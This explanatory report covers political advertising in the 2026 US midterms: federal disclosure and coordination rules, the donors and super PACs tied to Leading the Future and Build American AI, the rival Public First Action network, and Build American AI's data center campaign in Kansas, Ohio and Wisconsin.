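# Build American AI and America PAC: Advertising in the 2026 US Midterms

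## How outside groups pay for US election advertising

Two outside groups with different aims and donors bought advertising around the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Build American AI, a nonprofit, ran a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to promote data centers, the large computing sites that run artificial intelligence. It has ties to Leading the Future, a committee that gets most of its money from Greg and Anna Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. America PAC, the political committee that Elon Musk created in 2024, bought mostly digital ads and mail in US Senate races. No published source shows the two groups working together.

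Build American AI and America PAC are outside groups, meaning they do not belong to a candidate or party. How much the public can learn about an outside group's advertising depends on the group's legal form and the ad's wording. Most of the rules come from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which receives and publishes federal campaign finance reports, and the rest come from tax law.

### Super PACs, 501(c)(4)s and 527s

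A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give money to candidates. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can give to candidates, but it may take no more than $5,000 a year from any one donor. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court permitted unlimited election spending by companies and unions in *Citizens United v. FEC*. That case did not deal with committees that pool other people's money. A later case, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, and decisions by the Federal Election Commission (FEC) made super PACs possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The law firm Venable's guide, *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), explains that a new super PAC must register with the FEC within 10 days of starting to raise or spend money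 on a federal election.

A super PAC's donor list may not show where its money originally came from, because a donor can be an organization that keeps its own donors private. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gives the example of Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC active in the midterms. It reported $15.4 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backs candidates who favor AI regulation. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, but one of them, the AI company Anthropic, has announced gifts totaling $40 million.

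Public First Action and Build American AI are both 501(c)(4)s, named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" nonprofits. Such a group may do some political work as long as politics is not its main activity, and it generally does not have to name its donors. It files a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but the public copy omits donors' names and arrives late. A group that uses the calendar year for its accounts must file its 2026 return by May 2027, or by November 2027 with an extension.

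Section 527 of the tax code covers political organizations of every kind, including super PACs. But "527" usually means a group that organizes under that section and does not register with the FEC, because its ads stop short of asking people to vote for or against federal candidates. Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked John Kerry's war record in 2004, was one such group. These groups report to the IRS and must disclose payments of $500 or more and donors who give $200 or more in a year, so they are a poor choice for a donor who wants privacy. Neither Build American AI nor America PAC is a 527 in this narrower sense.

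### Independent expenditures and issue ads

Two invented scripts show why wording matters:

- "On November 3, vote against Jane Roe for Senate."
- "Data centers bring jobs to Ohio, so let's build them here."

If a group buys the ad about Roe without consulting any campaign, it makes an independent expenditure, which is uncoordinated spending on a message that expressly supports or opposes a candidate. The law doesn't limit the amount. According to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*, the group must report the ad's cost to the agency once its spending on the race passes a threshold, but the campaign that benefits doesn't have to report anything.

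The data center script is an issue ad, which promotes a policy or an industry without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. A 501(c)(4) that pays for such an ad does not report it to the FEC, so only the script about Roe has its cost recorded in federal campaign filings. The total for an issue campaign has to come from the sponsor's announcements or be pieced together from broadcasters' files and price estimates.

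Federal law does not define "issue ad", as the Institute for Free Speech's *Rules for Political Advertising on Television and Radio* (2014) notes. The term covers ads that fall outside the categories the law does define, and the main boundary is "express advocacy". The FEC's training materials, *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024), list phrases that count as express advocacy, including "Reject the incumbent" and "Support your Democratic nominee". "Vote Pro-Environment" also counts if the ad shows the names or faces of candidates with that position. An ad without the word "vote" is still express advocacy if a reasonable person could take it only as encouragement to elect or defeat a particular candidate.

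Between the two scripts lies a third kind of ad, the "electioneering communication", which names a federal candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote. The FEC's training materials give the case of a health care company that spends $15,000 on radio ads in late October. The ads ask listeners to call their senators, one of whom is up for re-election, about a constitutional amendment. The company must report the ads within 24 hours, because they meet every part of the definition:

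- they go out by broadcast, cable or satellite;
- they name a federal candidate;
- they run within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary;
- they can reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district.

Groups must report this spending once it reaches $10,000. The 60-day period before the 2026 general election began on 4 September. The definition excludes the internet, newspapers and mail, so an online video with the same words would not trigger this report. An ad that praises data centers without naming a candidate would not trigger it in any medium.

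Disclosure requirements depend on the buyer's legal form, even for an issue ad. A super PAC must report all of its spending to the FEC, so if it ran an ad with the data center script, its regular reports would include the cost. It would also have to put a "paid for by" notice on the ad. Under FEC rules, a nonprofit needs that notice only when its ad contains express advocacy, asks for political contributions or meets the electioneering definition.

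### When spending and donors become public

A PAC must report its independent expenditures within 48 hours once they total $10,000 on a race, and again for each further $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. This rule applies until the 20th day before the election. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. For the election on 3 November 2026, the change came on 15 October. Each filing names the candidate and labels the spending as supporting or opposing that person. The filer also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it acted independently.

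The filing deadline depends on when an ad first reaches the public, not when the PAC pays for it. In one of the FEC's training examples, a PAC runs an $8,000 television ad for a Senate candidate on 5 October and a $3,000 radio ad against his opponent on 13 October, and pays for both at the end of November. Neither ad reaches the $10,000 reporting threshold alone. But the FEC adds up spending by race, not by candidate, so the radio ad brings the total to $11,000 and the PAC must file within 48 hours of that ad's first airing. The PAC includes the same spending in its next regular report, so adding the two sets of filings together counts the money twice.

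Super PACs disclose their donors later than their ads, in monthly or quarterly reports that list everyone who has given more than $200 in the year. The last such report before the 2026 vote covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was due on 3 December. A donor who gave on 15 October could therefore pay for the heaviest weeks of advertising and remain unnamed until a month after the election, even though the ads appeared in filings within a day.

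A 501(c)(4) loses some donor privacy if it makes independent expenditures itself. It must then file FEC Form 5, with the same 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines, and a quarterly report once it has spent more than $250 on an election. Until 2018, an FEC regulation required such groups to name only some of their donors. A federal court struck down that regulation in *CREW v. FEC*, and the FEC now tells filers in its training materials to list each contributor who gave more than $200 in the year with respect to the election. In the FEC's example, a nonprofit receives $1,600 from one donor for election ads and $1,400 from another for no stated purpose, then spends $3,000 on a newspaper ad for a House candidate. The nonprofit lists both donors on the form and notes that the first gift was for election ads.

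Few groups make independent expenditures without registering as political committees. The FEC (2025) reported $4.43 billion in independent expenditures for the 2023–24 election cycle, including $2.72 billion by super PACs. Individuals, companies, nonprofits and others that were not political committees reported $86 million, or about 2 percent of the total. The requirement to name donors may be one reason. A nonprofit that wants to influence an election can instead give to a super PAC, whose filings name the nonprofit but not its donors, or run only issue ads.

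### Coordination and the canvassing opinion

When a group produces an ad in cooperation with a campaign, or at the campaign's request or suggestion, the law treats the cost of the ad as a contribution to that campaign. Super PACs and corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, may not contribute to candidates, so they may not buy ads coordinated with a campaign.

The FEC decides whether an ad is coordinated with a test of three parts, which the FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out. All three must hold:

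1. Someone other than the candidate or party pays for the ad.
2. The content is of a listed kind, such as express advocacy, reuse of a campaign's own material, or any mention of a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's state or district within 90 days of the election.
3. The payer and the campaign have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. The campaign may have asked for the ad or helped to choose its audience, or a shared consultant may have passed on the campaign's plans. No formal agreement is necessary.

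Under most of the test's conduct standards, information from a public source does not count against the payer, and a candidate's own website is a public source. Campaigns therefore post the messages they would like outside groups to spread, a practice called redboxing. Issue ads can fall outside the test altogether. A nonprofit could discuss an ad about data centers with a candidate without the ad counting as coordinated, so long as it named no candidate or party and reused no campaign material, because it would not meet the content part of the test.

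In March 2024 the FEC opened a wider gap in the rules by letting outside groups plan door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. Texas Majority PAC, a committee registered in Texas and not with the FEC, had requested an advisory opinion on whether it could legally pay canvassers to visit more than 500 homes, with scripts that might explicitly ask for votes, and consult federal candidates about the program. According to the FEC's summary, *AO 2024-01* (2024), door-to-door scripts and leaflets are not "public communications", a term that covers broadcasting, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and paid online ads. The canvass therefore does not meet the content part of the test, and the group may plan it with the campaign. However, if the group provides the canvassers' findings about voters to a campaign for less than the market price, the discount counts as a contribution.

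The opinion matters here because of America PAC. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing*, Musk's committee reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars for Donald Trump in 2024, with substantial amounts going to coordinated canvassing. The center, a watchdog group, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked a federal court in Washington on 6 May 2026 to set the opinion aside, arguing that it lets outside spenders "outsource and conceal" campaign costs (CREW, 2026). The opinion covers only canvassing. Paid digital ads and mass mail, which made up most of America PAC's buying in the midterms, are public communications, and the ban on coordination applies to them in full regardless of the suit's outcome.

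### The Supreme Court and the FEC in 2026

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that political parties may spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their candidates, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reported. The decision removed limits that were more than 50 years old. It does not apply to super PACs, which are not party committees and cannot coordinate with candidates because a separate rule bars them from contributing to candidates. The summary of CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026) is less precise, referring to spending by "a political committee", a term that would include super PACs.

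The FEC could not enforce any of these rules during the campaign because it needs four commissioners to act and had only two. Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, says the agency lost its quorum on 1 May 2025 and could no longer settle enforcement cases, make rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits. Staff continued to review and publish campaign finance reports, so the filings for the 2026 midterms exist in the usual form, but the commission could not rule on complaints that an ad presented as independent was not.

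The law stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC can enforce it once a quorum returns, and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. Civil penalties have a five-year limit, so a violation from October 2026 can be penalized until October 2031. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, counted more than 300 pending cases at the start of December, nearly a third of them close to that limit. A Senate committee had just approved two Republican nominees, enough to bring the commission to four members, and the full Senate expected to vote on them on 7 December, five weeks after the election.

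## The donors and super PACs behind Build American AI

Build American AI belongs to a network of political groups led by Leading the Future. Only Leading the Future, as a super PAC, has to name its donors, so public records contain much more detail about who funded the network's candidate ads than about who funded Build American AI, the nonprofit that promoted data centers.

### From the donors to the candidate ads

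Three donors supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money in its first months. According to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September. The AI search company Perplexity added $100,000, and bank interest brought the total to $50.3 million.

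The same filing also lists $12.5 million each under the names of Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. These entries are marked "partnership attribution", meaning that the committee credits each founder with half of the firm's $25 million, and the filing's total excludes them. The firm gave another $25 million in February 2026, bringing its contributions to $50 million, alongside $25 million from the Brockmans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, puts the super PAC's receipts at $75.1 million.

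Koltai gives a much higher figure, $125 million from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders. This probably counts the firm's money twice, because $125 million is the sum of the Brockmans' $25 million, the firm's $50 million and the $50 million attributed to the founders.

Leading the Future has also used the $125 million figure for a wider set of organizations, telling NOTUS that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised that much in the second half of 2025. By April 2026, the network's total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

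Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, which buy the ads. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, and Koltai found that $20 million each went to Think Big and American Mission. The same donors funded both groups, but Think Big advertises to Democratic voters and American Mission to Republican ones. A Think Big ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while an American Mission ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Gober used to be chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, the other spender in this report.

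The network spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures in 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. Half of that supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, $8.2 million, paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York. The total includes $2.5 million from Building the Future, a super PAC the network added late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers.

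It is hard to tell who made the ads. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the center filed with the FEC on 5 May. The complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying their suppliers through shell companies. Each super PAC had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to one of two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The two corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and the FEC had no quorum to rule on the complaint.

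### What is public about Build American AI

Citation Needed lists Build American AI as an affiliate of Leading the Future that runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organizing against stricter AI regulation, and marks its funding as undisclosed. Any money Leading the Future gave the nonprofit would appear in the super PAC's filings, but a donor's direct gift to Build American AI would not appear in any public filing.

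The network's announced totals offer a rough clue to the size of such gifts. In April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, when Leading the Future itself had received about $75 million. Part of the $65 million difference may have gone to Build American AI. But announced totals can include pledges, and Leading the Future was still expecting $25 million from the Brockmans that never came.

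Build American AI advertised for the network before it turned to data centers. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans, in eight states, including Arizona and Pennsylvania. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online log of campaign filings, the support took the form of "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI. The log classes these as issue ads, so the nonprofit did not have to disclose their cost. Such ads can benefit a politician without telling people to vote for them.

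### What the network wants

The network's main demand is a single national AI law that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The Senate had earlier removed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws, so the industry needed a friendlier Congress to pass such a measure.

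Leading the Future presents itself as asking for regulation. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said in June that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The group was blunter about state laws in an early ad against Bores, warning that laws like New York's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

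These statements leave open how strict the national law would be. If it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, there would be less regulation overall, which Citation Needed describes as the network's purpose.

### OpenAI's statement and Brockman's withdrawal

Brockman's gifts led many people to treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI rejected that description on 1 June 2026 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the group or have visibility into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote. It also criticized "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement, without accusing any group by name.

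OpenAI's employees had pushed for a statement. *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May. OpenAI's post reassured some of them, but Transformer was less satisfied. Leading the Future's filings don't contradict OpenAI's denial that it gave money, but they show that OpenAI's president and his wife supplied a third of the super PAC's receipts.

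Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC, Leading the Future, had caused at the company. The super PAC had said the couple would give $50 million, with the second half due in early 2026. The public learned of the change only at the end of September, when The New York Times obtained the message, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (2026).

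In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives had formed in June to oppose Leading the Future, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026) and The Next Web.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit led by Brad Carson, is at the top of the rival network. It campaigns for AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. The table shows the transfers Koltai found in both networks' FEC filings.

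| Giver | Recipient | Party focus | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican | $20 million |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy | Democratic | $15.4 million |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values | Republican | $7.9 million |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | Both | $1 million |
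| Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy | Democratic | $4 million |
| Public First PAC | Defending Our Values | Republican | $0.3 million |

Public First Action, like Build American AI, can keep its donors private, and most of them remain unknown. It announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July. The super PACs' donors are public and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, who gave $100,000 each to Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values.

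Anthropic (2026) wants governments to be able to check AI companies' safety claims, penalize unsafe practices and eventually slow or block models that could cause a catastrophe. It also supports several state laws that require AI developers to be more transparent. The two networks therefore disagree about both state laws and how strict regulation should be.

### Anthropic's condition on its gifts

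Anthropic says neither of its gifts may "be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. But Public First Action sent $24.3 million directly to its three super PACs, which exist to influence elections.

Public First Action can fund the super PACs and still keep to the condition by paying them from other donors' money and using Anthropic's for public education and policy work. By the end of June, it had raised more than $60 million from other donors, over twice what it passed to the super PACs. Outsiders cannot check whether it keeps to the condition, because the FEC filings do not show whose gifts paid for each transfer.

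Even if Public First Action keeps Anthropic's gifts separate, they can indirectly help its election work. The gifts pay for activities the group might otherwise have to fund itself, which leaves more of its other money for the super PACs. They may also raise the legal limit on its political spending. Under the usual interpretation of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must keep political spending below half of its total spending, so spending more on education allows the group to spend more on elections.

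The condition became public in April 2026, when Transformer reported it in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer had asked Anthropic whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, many news outlets, including Transformer, had assumed that the gift would pay for election ads. Transformer argued that the misunderstanding helped Public First Action by making the group seem to have more money for elections than it did.

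Transformer also cited a Public First Action ad that shows how unclear the boundary is. The group told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. It praised him without telling anyone how to vote, so the ad did not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules. Build American AI's awareness campaigns for state legislators were similar in form.

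### The fight over Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary winner was likely to win the seat.

Think Big spent more than $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending in his favor vary. Jobs and Democracy had spent $10.8 million by the day before the vote, according to the log of campaign filings, with late filings still to come. The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs on his side. Fortune's figure is very close to the log's total of $18.9 million for both sides, so it may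 include the money spent against him.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote without heavy spending by either network. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation, according to Fortune. Public First, which backed Bores, had spent more than Leading the Future.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI and a critic of Leading the Future, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. That may be partly true, but Bores also had more than $10 million of advertising in his favor over the same months, so his rise in the polls doesn't show which of the two helped him.

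### Where the money went and what the ads left out

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) combined FEC records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

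The 5 percent is a share of everything the networks spent on candidates, most of which went to the primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts their general election spending at $8.5 million by late October, which brings the total to about $59 million. Five percent of that is roughly $3 million, or about a third of the general election money. The networks preferred safe seats, but the bigger change was that they spent so little after the primaries.

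The analysis also appeared before the campaign's last days. The Next Web reported that Leading the Future finished with about $10 million in general election spending, including $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost a competitive race in South Carolina. That $4.8 million was about 6 percent of the $79 million AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle, so the final share for contested races was higher than 5 percent.

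Koltai's study for the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates, with examples from Google's public archive of political ads. Both networks changed the political message of their ads to suit the audience. In Texas, super PACs on the Public First side backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with ads that seemed friendly or hostile to Donald Trump depending on which voters they targeted. Koltai found that it was common for ads not to mention AI. Neither of the Texas ads did, nor did the ads for McAdams and Gober from Leading the Future's side.

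A viewer of such an ad would have no reason to connect it with AI regulation. But online video was only part of the campaign. Think Big reported spending $2.13 million against Bores in a single June filing, about $2 million of it on television. The network also argued about AI law in at least one race, in its early ad about a "chaotic patchwork."

### Public hostility and the retreat from candidate ads

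Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks cut their spending because the public had turned against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) supports the idea, finding that 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area.

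Another poll, by Data for Progress, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio directly about the super PACs. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was backing that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. Voters are less likely to know who paid for an ad if it never mentions AI.

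Neither network has confirmed this explanation. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge, and a Public First spokesperson said Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". The Brockmans had stopped giving, but a shortage of money cannot explain the retreat, because Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election and still had just over $20 million afterward.

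Public First's spending also fits the theory poorly. The group campaigns for regulation, so anger at the AI industry should have helped it. But it spent nothing on general election races until late October, and only $1.1 million by October 26. Voters may have disliked all AI money, whatever its purpose, or Public First may have had other reasons to hold back.

The networks may have planned to spend early. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants allies in both parties has good reason to spend there. Sledge himself suggested that the aim in safe seats may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill.

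Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted about $103 million from the two industries in the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the entire general election, so nearly all of the $103 million must have come from crypto. Fairshake's approach allowed spending in close races, so Leading the Future seems to have stayed out of most of them for a reason more particular to AI.

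Public hostility was probably one reason Leading the Future's network became more cautious, but the evidence suggests that voters did not drive it out of politics. The network put almost half of its general election money into the South Carolina race, even though the Democrat there, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline".

The retreat may also have been smaller than FEC records suggest, because those records leave out issue ads. On 31 August, two months after Bores lost, Build American AI announced its data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. If the network's donors moved money from candidate ads to that campaign, Sledge's analysis would show only a fall in spending.

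## Build American AI's data center campaign

Build American AI announced its data center campaign on 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the election. The nonprofit planned to spend millions of dollars in battleground states, beginning with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* that the money would go toward advertising, "grassroots engagement", research, public education and earned media (unpaid press coverage). The campaign was directed at state lawmakers as well as voters, and the group expected to continue it past election day and expand it as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions.

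The AI industry had a direct interest in all three states. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned large data centers in Ohio and Wisconsin. Kansas had many projects on the way, and a possible moratorium on construction had come up in both parties' primaries for governor.

The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, came from Republican politics. He had been a vice president at the digital firm Targeted Victory and a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. He ran the group with an operative from Democratic circles, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, a critical newsletter article (Ecarma, 2026).

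### The $50 million

Build American AI disclosed that it had about $50 million in cash. It did not disclose the campaign's budget or how much it would spend in each state.

Some of the coverage treated the group's cash as the campaign's budget. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) described a "$50 million war chest" that the group was ready to spend in key states, and Ecarma wrote that it was spending tens of millions. The announcement promised only "millions", which could mean $3 million or $40 million. The group also had other work to pay for, including ads for a national AI law.

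Most of the campaign's money probably did not come from Leading the Future. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads About How AI Data Centers Are Actually Good* that the super PAC was reportedly funding the campaign. But its filings show that it had given the nonprofit just $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By early November 2026, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission, which leaves at most $12 million for everything else. At least $38 million of the campaign's money must have come from other undisclosed sources.

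### What the group asked for

The campaign argued that the United States should build the infrastructure it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. New data centers and energy projects "must benefit communities first", according to the announcement. Curi said the campaign was betting that voters would accept construction if the industry covered its own costs, paid local taxes and gave communities a choice.

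The promise about costs matters most to household budgets. A large data center can need new power plants and transmission lines. Utilities usually recover these costs through the rates all their customers pay, so households may end up paying for equipment required by a single data center. One remedy is a "large-load tariff", a separate set of rates and terms for very big users. Another is a voluntary commitment, such as the ratepayer-protection pledge President Trump introduced earlier in 2026, under which companies pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon all signed it, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). When Build American AI said that developers should pay their share, it was therefore asking the biggest companies for little more than they had already promised.

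The investor Gavin Baker made a more detailed version of the industry's case on X, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread it. Baker argued that large-load tariffs could protect other customers and that newer data centers could use much less fresh water. Recycled water and closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly, make this possible, and Baker wanted rules requiring such systems in new projects. He also cited Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base.

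On the day of the announcement, Trump argued for data centers much more bluntly on Truth Social. "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," he wrote. He said communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and urged people to "let Data Reign". Axios contrasted the post with the industry's "far more disciplined" effort to persuade skeptics. The post was unhelpful to a campaign that offered communities a choice, and Democrats quickly used it to portray AI as a billionaires' project forced on ordinary people.

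### Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models

Build American AI named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as examples for other states to follow. Colorado gave the group a Democratic ally in Governor Jared Polis, who had been enthusiastic about data centers. Georgia offers data centers tax exemptions.

Texas was a stranger choice. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had pursued data center development, but data centers became an issue in his race against Gina Hinojosa. By late August, he was promising to remove their state sales tax exemption and hold up projects to review their energy use, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted companies to pay for their own infrastructure, and he paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Trump said of Abbott's shift, "I think it's a mistake." Build American AI disagreed, telling Curi that Abbott had the right balance in making companies pay for what they consume.

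Build American AI, which promotes data centers, was praising Governor Abbott just after he had stopped approving new connections to the grid. One likely reason is that a pause for an audit is better for the industry than a moratorium of the kind under discussion in Kansas. A moratorium stops construction altogether, while a pause can end with conditions that large companies can afford. Praising Abbott also gave Republicans a position they could defend in an election year. Axios reported that Republicans in important races had spent weeks adjusting their positions as data centers became unpopular.

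The three models do not form a single policy, however. Georgia gives data centers the kind of tax break Abbott wanted to end in Texas. The group praised Abbott's position on who pays for power and infrastructure, which a legislator in Ohio or Wisconsin could adopt with or without a tax exemption.

### The ads

Before it took up data centers, Build American AI ran its first large campaign over the winter to collect supporters' names. The ads asked people to help the US industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home" by giving their contact details. Political ad data from Google and Meta show that the ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March and had drawn 10 million to 12 million views, according to Transformer. The group then claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. If nearly all of them came through the ads, as Transformer's account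 suggests, each name cost a little over a dollar.

Ecarma looked at the group's ads on Facebook in early September, just after the new campaign began, and described several kinds:

- Many asked people to sign a letter to Congress calling for a "comprehensive national AI plan". The letter also asked for money to expand the power grid and chip production, and for the whole country to adopt AI under one set of rules.
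- An ad that ran in August warned that "when AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt".
- Patriotic ads showed American flags and insisted that "America must lead the AI race".
- Another set criticized Wall Street elitism and promoted AI as a route to "a more inclusive economy", with stock photos of young Black professionals.

In the last two, the group adapts its pitch to conservative and liberal audiences, much as the network's super PACs did in their candidate ads. But none of the wording Ecarma quotes mentions data centers, Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin. The closest is the letter's request for investment in the grid. Most of the ads promote the network's older goal of replacing state AI laws with a national law. At least one ran before September, so these examples may reflect the group's usual advertising more than what it made for the three states.

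The group argued for data centers more directly in its own social media posts. One post began, "Data centers are not evil," and described them as "job providers" and "service providers" that run the technology people use to read such posts. In another, the group accused the industry's critics of "betting against America" and against workers who use AI.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, also ran ads for data centers, through a separate network of state groups with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. One of them, Connected Ohio, advertised in a state that Build American AI had also chosen. According to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026), the coalition's ads answered common complaints about water, energy, land and jobs, and ended with a line such as "Oregon's data centers: committed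 to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't." Moore found that ads from five of the state groups had almost 54 million views on YouTube. Ohioans who remember an ad about data centers paying their own costs may well have seen the coalition's rather than Build American AI's.

### Claims about jobs and power bills

Build American AI often says data centers create good jobs. One of its posts defended the people who build the centers and added, "Their jobs are not temporary." Ecarma disputes this, citing work from the Brookings Institution and reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Most of the jobs a data center creates directly are in construction and end when the building is complete. Even a large site usually needs fewer than 200 permanent staff.

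The post is easier to defend as a statement about careers. An electrician can move from one site to the next for as long as the boom lasts, and Baker argues that the boom has raised demand for electricians, plumbers and welders. But the claim is misleading for a town deciding on one project, which has to consider the jobs that will stay there. Tax revenue is often a better argument for the town, as Quincy's example shows, though its value depends on which taxes the state has agreed to waive.

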